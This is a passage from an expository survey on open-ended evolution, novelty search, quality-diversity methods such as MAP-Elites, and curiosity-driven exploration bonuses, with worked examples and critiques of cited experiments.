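In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four conditions that a world must meet for its evolution to be open-ended, rather than a test for finished systems.

1. Individuals must pass some non-trivial minimum test before they can reproduce. On Earth the test is surviving and building a copy of oneself.
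2. New individuals must create new ways to pass the test. For example, giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world, because no designer could foresee every opportunity.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may limit their size or complexity.

The list includes neither competition nor a fitness score. Soros and Stanley argue that ranking individuals could eliminate the ancestors of later discoveries, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. The minimum test only has to exclude trivial organisms, and making it too strict leaves evolution little room to explore. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) treat the test's strictness as a way to control the speed and open-endedness of evolution.

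The conditions help explain some of the earlier results. Avida's reward list violates the second condition, because new organisms never add a task to it. Geb violates the fourth, because its networks cannot exceed 20 neurons. Tierra is harder to explain. Its programs must copy themselves, and parasites created an opportunity for hyper-parasites. If Tierra fails a condition, the third is the most likely, because a jump goes to the nearest matching pattern. If it meets all four, the conditions are not sufficient, a possibility that Soros and Stanley leave open.

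Chromaria is an artificial world built to test the conditions for open-ended evolution. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start in the centre and look for a place to settle. A creature can reproduce only if it settles where the colours it senses roughly match its own. At first the only suitable places are along the coloured border. But settled creatures stay where they are, so each new colour pattern creates a place where others may settle.

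The experiment tested only the second condition. In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, so no new places to settle appeared. Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds, up to 50,000 reproductions. The normal populations spread out and developed new colours, while the controls stagnated. In one world, the average variance in the creatures' positions was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the controls. In the other, it was 1,579 in the normal runs and 625 in the controls.

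The difference is large but almost inevitable, because the control removed every new place to settle. The result also comes from one world over a fairly short period. It shows that Chromaria depends on its creatures making opportunities for one another, but other open-ended systems may not, and Chromaria might eventually stop producing new forms.

### Searching for lifelike worlds

Researchers have traditionally found promising artificial worlds by adjusting the rules by hand and watching what happens. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human observer with a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, here trained on images and text. The method, ASAL, runs many simulations and uses the model to evaluate the videos.

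ASAL can search for a simulation that produces a chosen target, one that keeps producing something new, or a collection of simulations that differ in interesting ways. Kumar and colleagues applied it to several kinds of world, including Boids, which simulates flocking, and Lenia, in which smooth patterns move and change shape. It found previously unseen lifeforms in both. It also found new cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to their neighbours. They call these open-ended in the same way as Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton.

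ASAL removes much of the trial and error and could help with Geb's problem of behaviour that nobody can interpret. But its results depend on what the foundation model detects as new, so it needs a definition of open-endedness that includes an observer. It also searches within families of worlds that people have already designed, and finding better rules within such a family is different from building a world that keeps producing new things by itself.

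### What the plateaus imply for learning agents

Avida supports the claim that learning on a fixed set of tasks levels off, since its rewards run out. Its organisms also failed to evolve EQU without intermediate rewards, which resembles the difficulty of training a robot rewarded only at the exit of a large maze.

Tierra's creatures were one another's environment, so the challenges they faced kept changing, but the system still levelled off. Training agents against opponents that keep improving may have the same limit. It can make agents much better at one game, as it did with AlphaGo, without giving them new games to learn. Chromaria suggests designing environments in which solving one task creates others.

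Evolution differs from the training of learning agents in several ways. It favours whatever reproduces, which need not be more capable. Tierra's parasites, for example, succeeded by losing an ability. The biosphere's diversity is spread over millions of species, none of which can do everything, whereas developers want a single agent to gain skills and keep them. Evolution is also a cruder method than those used to train most neural networks. A plateau in Tierra is therefore only indirect evidence about neural networks.

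Scale is another difference. Geb had at most 400 agents, and each Avida population tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Larger worlds might keep producing novelty for longer, though Soros and Stanley doubt that time is all that is missing. Language models also start from a large body of human writing, the product of a long open-ended process, while Tierra started from 80 instructions.

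Lenski and colleagues could reward the steps towards EQU because they already knew which simpler functions it builds on. Nobody knows the equivalent steps for a problem that is still unsolved. Soros and Stanley used novelty search to find the first creature that could settle in Chromaria. Novelty search rewards behaviour for being different from what came before.

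## Novelty as a search criterion

Artificial life researchers removed the fitness score from their worlds to make evolution more creative. Lehman and Stanley (2008) wanted the same benefit in ordinary engineering problems. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, they argued that scoring a search on its progress towards a goal can prevent it from reaching that goal. Their method, novelty search, therefore ignores the goal.

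### Deception

A score is deceptive when following it leads a search into a dead end. Straight-line distance to the exit is deceptive in a maze where one corridor runs almost to the exit but ends at a wall. A robot that drives to the end of that corridor scores better than one that has started on the longer route to the exit, so selection keeps the first and discards the second. Once the population has gathered at the wall, almost any small change to a robot's network lowers the robot's score.

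Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around people's fingers when they pull them apart. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. A score based on how far apart the fingers are would penalise this necessary move.

Many evolutionary algorithms try to keep the population varied, for example by making similar networks compete mainly with one another. This can delay the problem, but selection still follows the misleading score.

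### The novelty search algorithm

Novelty search needs a behaviour description, which is a list of numbers summarising what a robot did, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. In the maze, the description is the position where the robot stops.

1. Run each new network in the maze and record its behaviour description.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and the archive.
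3. Calculate the new robot's novelty, which is its average distance from those k behaviours.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
5. Choose the most novel robots as parents, mutate their networks and repeat.

As a formula, the novelty of robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. The program also checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only so that it knows when to stop.

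For example, suppose a maze measures 10 units by 10, with the start at (0, 0) and the exit at (10, 10). Earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (10, 7), (10, 6) and (9, 7), and the last three points are in a dead end below the exit. With k = 3, three possible new robots would score as follows.

| New robot stops at | Distance to exit | Distances to 3 nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 6), in the dead end | 4.1 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.1 |
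| (4, 3), in an unexplored corridor | 9.2 | 5, 6.4, 6.7 | 6.0 |
| (10, 10), at the exit | 0 | 3, 3.2, 4 | 3.4 |

Novelty search ranks the robot in the corridor above the one in the dead end, the reverse of goal-driven search. It also scores the robot at the exit below the one in the corridor, because it does not take the exit into account. The scores change as the search goes on. Once robots have stopped at (4, 3), (4, 4) and (3, 3), another that stops at (3, 4) has a novelty of only 1.1, the same as the robot in the dead end.

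Novelty search differs from exhaustive search because it looks for new behaviours, and there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Millions of different networks drive into the same wall, and novelty search treats them all as one behaviour.

### Mazes and a walking robot

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared novelty search with goal-driven search on two mazes. Both searches used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, and they differed only in how they scored the networks. A third version used random scores.

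| | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average robots tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs that succeeded | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

To solve the hard maze, robots had to pass through areas much farther from the exit than the dead ends. Scoring robots by their closeness to the exit was no more useful in this maze than scoring them at random.

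Removing two of the hard maze's outer walls made novelty search ineffective. Robots could now drive into the empty space outside, where small changes in direction led to endless new stopping places, so they could score well without learning anything about corridors. Goal-driven search did no better. One method succeeded five times and the other twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

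Lehman and Stanley then tested novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot whose task was to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The behaviour description recorded the robot's position every second. At first the robots fell over, and the search rewarded them for falling in new ways. Once the search had found the easy ways to fall, a robot had to stay upright longer to do anything new.

Across 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-driven search. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-driven search. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40 per cent of the goal-driven runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps.

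The comparison was not quite equal because the behaviour description included the robot's whole path, while the fitness score used only the final distance. Lehman and Stanley reply that a fitness score could not have used the path without favouring a particular style of walking. The maze results do not have this problem, since both scores used only the final position.

### The argument against objectives

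Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), extended this idea to science, education and invention. The extracts in FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a set of reading notes on the book, contain an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. An ambitious achievement is many stepping stones away.
2. Those stepping stones rarely resemble the achievement.
3. A measure of progress towards the achievement therefore overlooks them, and often leads people away from them.
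4. New and interesting things tend to make further new things possible.
5. So people are more likely to achieve something great if they collect new and interesting things than if they aim for it.

Ambitious achievements take many steps, more or less by the definition of "ambitious" used here. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well when the goal is only one stepping stone away, but this exception makes their argument difficult to test. The Moon landing was an ambitious objective that people set in advance and reached, yet a defender of the argument could say that by 1961 it was only one stepping stone away.

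The claim about resemblance relies on historical examples. Engineers developed vacuum tubes without computers in mind, and the microwave oven came from radar. These are good examples, but Stanley and Lehman chose them knowing what the earlier inventions led to. To learn how common the pattern is, someone would also have to count the steps that inventors took with the final invention in mind. The people who built radar also had an objective, although it wasn't heating food, so the example supports having many people pursue different goals and borrow from one another rather than work without goals.

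Measures of progress can mislead, as they did in the hard maze and in the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU, but a different measure may not. If the maze robot's fitness were the remaining distance along the corridors, the dead end would score badly and the deception would disappear. Calculating that distance requires a map of the maze, and nobody has the equivalent for an unsolved problem. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful guidance its score gives. This is plausible as a tendency, but there are exceptions, such as AlphaGo, which became better than any human player by training to win.

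The argument is weakest in its claim that novelty leads to stepping stones. In the maze without outer walls, nearly all the new behaviours led to nothing useful. Stanley and Lehman reply that the real world, like the walls of a maze, restricts which new things are possible, so people who keep finding new things must learn how it works. Whether this holds depends on the problem, since it is easy to produce endless new strings of random letters without learning anything.

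Failure on deceptive problems does not support a general case against objectives. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Goal-driven search fails on such problems by definition, but the definition does not show that most ambitious problems are deceptive or that novelty search would do better on them. Lehman and Stanley are more careful in the 2011 paper than in the book, and warn readers of the paper not to conclude that novelty search is "better". The experiments do justify the narrower conclusion that when a search stalls, the score may be at fault, and it is worth keeping some candidates that score badly.

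### Combining novelty with performance

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution it has already found. Two robots that walk to the same place are equally novel, even if one walks better. Quality-diversity methods therefore search for many different behaviours and the best version of each.

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition rewards a creature for being novel and for outperforming its 15 nearest neighbours. A heavy creature therefore competes mainly with other heavy creatures rather than with the fastest creature overall.

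In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a simpler method that replaces the population with a grid-shaped archive.

1. The user chooses a performance score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell.
2. The program creates some random robots, tests them and puts each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
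3. It picks a robot from the grid at random and makes a changed copy.
4. It tests the copy. If the copy's cell is empty or contains a worse robot, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
5. It returns to step 3.

Suppose the performance score is speed and there are four cells. The grid starts with a short, light robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second, a short, heavy one at 0.2 and a tall, heavy one at 0.5. The cell for tall, light robots is empty.

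| Parent | Copy | Copy's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light | Tall, light | 0.1 | Takes the empty cell |
| Tall, light | Tall, heavy | 0.7 | Replaces the robot at 0.5 |
| Tall, heavy | Short, heavy | 0.15 | Discarded, because 0.2 is better |

The tall, light robot was the parent of the fastest robot in the final grid. An algorithm that kept only the three fastest robots would have discarded the parent immediately.

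Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. A 512 × 512 grid arranged the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than a goal-driven algorithm, novelty search with local competition or random sampling. It also found the best single network, even though the goal-driven algorithm optimized only for that. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four successful networks, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, as one would expect if unlike solutions serve as stepping stones.

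These results were preliminary, and Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the method has to test a great many candidates. The fixed grid also limits how open-ended the search can be. If a robot learned to fly, MAP-Elites would put it in the cell for its height and weight and compare its speed with that of robots that walk. The search can make no further progress once each cell contains the best possible robot.

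### Choosing what counts as different

Somebody has to choose how to describe behaviour, and that choice can reintroduce the goal. Lehman and Stanley described maze robots by their final positions because the task was to reach a position. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, point out that the direction a robot faces at the end would be a poor choice, because a robot could produce every possible value by turning on the spot.

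Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much the choice of behaviour description matters. Each candidate was a set of four points on a 100 × 100 grid, and random mutations moved the points. The task was to get the first point from one corner to the opposite corner, and the other three points were irrelevant. When the behaviour description contained all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed even after 2 million evaluations. Removing one irrelevant point from the description reduced the failures to 21. With only the relevant point, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average.

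They also treated pairs of squares as the same behaviour, as if folding the grid along a diagonal. One fold paired squares that were equally far from the target, which cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. The other fold made the description just as small, but it paired the starting corner with the target corner. Reaching the target therefore counted as the same behaviour as never moving, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

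Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that a good description groups candidates whose descendants have similar chances of success. But nobody can calculate those chances for a realistic problem without more or less solving it. Kistemaker and Whiteson find it ironic that a method meant to ignore fitness depends on knowledge so closely tied to fitness.

Novelty search requires the designer to know which features matter, though not which values of them are good, as Kistemaker and Whiteson recognise. This is a strong objection to the idea that the method does without objectives, but it does not make the method useless. The description of behaviour can also be crude. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into 16 squares and recorded only the square where each robot stopped, novelty search still solved it, in about 117,000 evaluations on average instead of 35,000. Describing each robot by its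 distance to the exit worked much less well, with 11 successes in 40 runs, because it treated places on opposite sides of the exit as the same.

Another response is to learn the behaviour space instead of designing it by hand, as the method in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) does. This reduces the designer's work, but the learned space still depends on the data and the learning method, and it may leave out the feature that turns out to matter.

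### Large behaviour spaces and minimal criteria

The more behaviours there are, the longer a search can spend on irrelevant ones. A description with two numbers, each with 10 distinguishable values, allows 100 possible behaviours, while one with six such numbers allows a million.

Lehman and Stanley found that a large behaviour description does not necessarily slow novelty search. They tested this in the hard maze by recording the robot's position 200 times during each run, which produced a description of 400 numbers. They suggested that NEAT helps by trying simple networks first, since chaotic behaviour usually requires a complex network.

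Kistemaker and Whiteson offer a different explanation, which is that a robot's earlier positions in the hard maze are a good guide to its final one, so recording them adds little. In the medium maze, where the connection is weaker, recording eight positions worked worse than recording one. But in a third, star-shaped maze, eight positions worked better, even though the connection was also weak. They suspected that many robots got stuck in the narrow corridors, so robots that had taken very different routes ended up in almost the same place. So even specialists may struggle to predict which description will work.

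One way to shrink the space is to add a minimal criterion, like the test that Chromaria's creatures had to pass before they could reproduce. A robot that fails the test gets a novelty score of zero, however unusual its behaviour. In the maze without outer walls, the test could be whether the robot stays inside the maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that such a test can speed up the search.

A minimal criterion brings some of the designer's knowledge back into the search. If every robot fails it at first, they all score zero and selection cannot favour any of them. If the criterion is too demanding, it starts to act like an objective. The version in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) restricts the search to behaviours with relatively high fitness. A strict enough version of this rule would fail in the hard maze, because it would exclude the low-scoring areas that robots have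 to cross. A criterion such as "stay inside the maze" is safer because it rules out useless behaviour without specifying where robots should go.

### Uniform sampling

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that the method eventually behaves like a uniform random search of behaviour space, trying every region about equally often. This makes the search very slow if the solution occupies only one region in a million.

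Even so, uniform sampling of behaviours is much better than uniform sampling of networks. Most random networks drive into a wall near the start, and a designer cannot directly request a network that stops in a distant corner. Doncieux and colleagues see uniform sampling of behaviours as a useful property of the method.

In the 2020 paper, Doncieux and colleagues also tested how novelty search changes the networks themselves. They mutated each network from the search thousands of times and recorded where the offspring ended up. Offspring of networks from novelty search reached more of the maze, and covered it more evenly, than those from goal-driven or random selection. This remained true long after the search had reached every accessible area. Areas become less novel once robots have visited them, so selection favours networks whose offspring can move somewhere else quickly. When the team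 stopped updating the set of past behaviours, the advantage disappeared.

A population like this should adapt faster if the task changes, and a uniform random search would not produce this effect. But Doncieux and colleagues expect the effect to be absent where most mutations ruin a behaviour, as they often do in walking.

Novelty search does not automatically cover a space evenly. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, ran it on a spiral path. Straight-line distances between points are larger on the outer turns than near the centre, so the search favoured the outer turns and neglected the centre. Archives of 50, 100 or 200 behaviours did not correct this, and the search returned to the centre reliably only with an archive of more than 1,000.

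Covering a maze evenly also has limited value. A robot can always stop slightly further along than the last one, so novelty search can keep producing new behaviours long after the population has mastered the maze. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find these robots underwhelming.

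## Surprise and learning progress as criteria

Novelty search compares behaviours only with one another, whereas other criteria also depend on the learner. The training program checks how well the agent predicts what will happen, or how well it does a task, and gives it a bonus for exploring where there seems to be something to learn. The usual formula is

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

where β controls how much the bonus matters. Researchers often call this bonus curiosity, but the word covers several different quantities.

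### Rarity, prediction error, information gain and learning progress

Count-based exploration gives an agent a larger reward for reaching states it has visited less often. A common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first.

Prediction error measures surprise. If the agent predicts the observation ô and then observes o, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖o − ô‖².

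Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

information gain = Σ p(θ | D) × log₂ [ p(θ | D) / p(θ) ]

Here θ is one possible theory of how the world works, p(θ) is its probability before the agent sees the data D, and p(θ | D) is its probability afterwards. The sum runs over all the theories. If eight theories are equally likely and one observation settles which is right, the gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

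Learning progress is the fall in error over time:

learning progress = earlier error − current error

Suppose a robot can visit four rooms, each with a panel of lights that are either on (1) or off (0). It predicts each light's next value with a number between 0 and 1, and its error is the average squared difference. The first room's lights never change, so the robot learned to predict them in a few visits. The second room has a television showing random noise, so the best guess for each pixel is 0.5, which always gives an error of 0.25. The third has a puzzle that the robot is starting to solve, and the fourth has a puzzle that is far too hard for it.

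| Room | Visits | Rarity bonus | Error an hour ago | Error now | Information gain (bits) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered room | 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Television | 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle in progress | 64 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Distant puzzle | 25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

If the robot is rewarded for reaching rare states, it returns to the room it has mastered. If it is rewarded for prediction error, it goes to the television. Rewarding information gain leads it to the distant puzzle, while rewarding learning progress leads it to the puzzle it is starting to solve.

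The information gains are those of a perfect reasoner who has narrowed the third room's rule to two possibilities and the fourth's to eight, and whose next observation will settle either one. The robot's network cannot use that observation in the fourth room. If the program calculated the gain from the robot's own limited beliefs, the puzzle there might score close to zero. Calculating information gain also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a probability for every theory. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) notes that the usual approximations are hard to scale to images.

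The rarity bonus depends on what counts as the same state. The table counts visits to rooms. If the program counted images instead, a television with 100 pixels, each either on or off, could show 2¹⁰⁰ different images. Nearly every image would be new, so the rarity bonus would favour the television too.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a screen of random noise, a failure known as the noisy television problem. It arises because the error has two parts. Suppose each observation is a predictable value g plus random noise ε that averages zero. If the agent predicts f, then

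expected squared error = (g − f)² + variance of ε

The first part, called epistemic uncertainty, reflects what the agent doesn't yet know, and more experience can reduce it. The second part, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the world, which experience can't remove. For a television pixel, g and f are both 0.5, so the first part is zero and the second is 0.25. If the rule in the third room involves no chance, more experience could remove the robot's whole error of 0.12 there. A bonus for total error will still always favour the television, because its error is larger and never falls.

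A learner that seeks surprise can also get stuck on events that are not random but are too hard for it to predict. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so a robot seeking surprise could keep crashing. Noise therefore depends partly on what the learner can perceive and represent.

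One remedy is to predict only the features of an image that the agent's actions affect, which excludes things like leaves moving in the wind. But this fails if the agent has a remote control for a noisy TV, because its actions then affect the screen. The method in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates the random part of the prediction error and subtracts it from the bonus. Subtracting this part is the right correction, but the agent needs a lot of data to tell noise from a pattern it hasn't learned yet.

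### Curiosity in games

Prediction error can work surprisingly well where there is little noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, many of them Atari games. The agents still often scored well. One likely reason is that dying in these games returns the player to a familiar opening screen, which the agent can already predict. People also design games to show players new things as they make progress, so the result is weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed to be interesting. When the team added a source of noise to a 3D maze, a television with a remote control, the agents learned much more slowly.

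Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, became the standard test of exploration. The player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward only about once every half a million steps.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. One neural network, whose random weights never change, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and its error is the bonus. The error is small on screens similar to those the second network has trained on and larger on unfamiliar ones, so the method in effect estimates how rare a screen is without needing to see exactly the same screen twice. The agent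 does not have to predict what happens next, so random events in the game do not make the prediction target random. The agent did better than the average human player without seeing any demonstrations, and it occasionally finished the first level.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues took another approach in 2019 with Go-Explore. They argued that agents driven by a bonus often lose track of promising places. An agent uses up the bonus on the way to a distant room, wanders off, and then has no reason to go back. Even if it tries to return, one random move can kill it. In Go-Explore, the agent therefore returns to a promising place first and starts exploring only once it gets there.

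1. The program shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image, so that similar screens count as one cell. It keeps an archive of cells, each with a saved copy of the game.
2. It picks a cell, favouring those it has rarely visited.
3. It loads the saved game, which puts the player straight back in that cell.
4. It explores from there with random moves.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a saved game if it has found a higher-scoring or shorter way to the same cell.

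Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. Its explorer moved at random and made no predictions, so much of the earlier difficulty must have been returning to promising places rather than recognising them. But a recorded route works only if the game repeats exactly, so a network had to be trained to follow the routes reliably when the game varied. A physical robot also cannot reload a saved state, although a later version of Go-Explore learned to travel back to a chosen cell.

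### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding prediction error in 1990, and a year later he proposed rewarding improvements in the predictor instead. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) develops the second idea into a general theory of curiosity. An agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.

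Suppose a robot has stored 1,000 readings from each of three lights, and its reward is the number of bits by which learning shortens its description of them. The first light is always off, and its readings take 10 bits to describe both before and after further learning. The second flickers at random and takes 1,000 bits both times. Neither light gives a reward, and a dark room or a screen of white noise would give none for the same reasons. The third light follows a rule that the robot has just worked out, so its description shrinks from 1,000 bits to 50, for a reward of 950. Once the robot has fully learned the rule, that reward stops as well.

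Schmidhuber calls this rate of improvement "interestingness", although it depends only on the learner, not on whether people would find the discovery worthwhile. For example, a robot could earn rewards for years by learning the tile patterns of one bathroom floor after another. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. This may be true in the long run, but it gives an agent with limited time no way to choose between learning physics and learning tile patterns. No general method can find the shortest description of any given data, so in practice the reward also depends on which patterns the agent's compressor can detect.

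Measuring progress is harder for a robot that does several things. Suppose its average error is 0.8 while it tries to grip objects and 0.2 while it looks around. If it switches from gripping to looking, its error falls by 0.6 although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues found that a robot rewarded for recent progress would keep switching activities for this reason.

They solved this by dividing the robot's experience into regions and measuring progress separately in each. The robot starts with a single region covering every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region holds too many examples, the program splits it in two along one sensor or action setting, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors. For each region, the program compares the average of recent errors with the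 average from slightly earlier, and it usually picks the action whose region shows the greatest improvement.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested learning progress as a criterion on a simulated robot that could drive and make sounds near a toy. One range of sounds made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot first concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict. It then moved on to the sounds that made the toy stand still, and rarely chose those that made the toy move at random.

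Across 100 runs, the robot driven by learning progress learned to predict the more complex part of this world about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first because the other was still busy with the easy sounds. In the run described in detail, the robot driven by learning progress took the lead only after about 3,000 actions.

Researchers put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. In 200 simulated runs based on recordings of the real robot, the robot always reached a period of frequent successful biting, and in 78 per cent of runs it also reached one of frequent successful hitting, although nobody had rewarded either skill. But the robot had only three on/off sensors, and its surroundings returned to rest after every action. Dividing experience into regions becomes much harder when the input is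 a camera image.

People may use a similar signal. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that people keep track of their own progress when they choose freely among learning activities. This makes learning progress a plausible criterion, but doesn't show that it is the best one for a machine.

Hou and colleagues adapted learning progress to neural networks that work with images. One network predicts the next observation. A second learns to predict the error that the previous version of the first would have made in the same situation. The agent's bonus is this expected error minus the first network's current error. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. In a noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and returned a random observation. They divided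 the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached.

| Bonus | Bins reached without noise (%) | Bins reached with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |

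Learning progress lost the least exploration when the team added noise, but it explored less than several other methods without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation among the five runs. The experiment supports using learning progress where an agent is likely to encounter noise, rather than everywhere.

### Learning progress for language-model agents

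The bonuses discussed so far mostly reward an agent for improving its predictions. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, distinguish these knowledge-based measures from competence-based ones, which depend on how well the agent reaches its goals. A robot might predict perfectly where a ball will land and still be unable to catch it. For an agent that practises many goals, learning progress usually means the change in its success rate on each goal.

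Success rates can also fall, because neural networks forget. If an agent's success at a goal drops from 90 to 60 per cent, its learning progress is −0.3, and a program that chooses the goal with the largest value will avoid this one just when the agent needs more practice at it. Many programs therefore use the absolute value, 0.3, as *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends.

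Chance makes these changes hard to measure. If an agent succeeds half the time and the program estimates this from 20 attempts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 0.11. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.16, so its absolute value averages about 0.13 even if the agent has learned nothing. The agent can therefore appear to be making progress on a goal that depends on a coin toss, which is a milder version of the noisy television problem. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.02 takes 1,250 attempts for each estimate. With 25,000 goals, that is about 31 million attempts every time the program updates its estimates.

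*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by having a language model predict its own success rate. The agent is a small language model that learns by reinforcement learning in Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects and growing plants and animals. A separately trained copy of the model estimates the agent's chance of success at a given goal. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the current estimate and one from an earlier saved version of this copy. Similar goals have similar internal representations in the model, so practising one also updates the estimates for the others.

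The main experiment used 25,000 goals. About 80 per cent were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed, and 0.1 per cent involved growing a carnivore, the hardest task. MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a 90 per cent success rate in every category within 500,000 episodes without help from experts. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores.

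MAGELLAN could also estimate success rates for goals it had never seen, with an average error of 0.11. Tracking each goal separately gave an error of 0.53, since that method assumed a success rate of zero for any new goal. However, an agent that used groups of goals defined by experts learned faster than MAGELLAN, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group. Gaven and colleagues warn against applying their results to real-world learning, since they used a small model in a controlled game.

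### The limits of past progress

Ideally, a program would choose tasks by how much the agent will improve if it practises them next. Nobody can measure that in advance, so nearly all methods use past progress instead. Past progress fails completely as a guide to tasks on which the agent has never succeeded. In the four-room example, the distant puzzle and the television both have a learning progress of zero. After the robot finishes the third room's puzzle, every room scores zero, even if what it learned there has made the distant puzzle learnable.

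Most methods deal with this by picking some tasks at random. In Little-Zoo, only about one in a thousand random picks is a carnivore goal. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals while the agent was making no progress on any of them, MAGELLAN had no advantage over simpler ways of estimating progress.

Even an accurate measure of past progress may be out of date, and it does not capture how practice on one task affects others. It can also underestimate agents that adapt quickly. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) notes that programs usually test an agent's immediate performance. It suggests measuring progress after the agent has had a chance to adapt to the task, but leaves this for future work.

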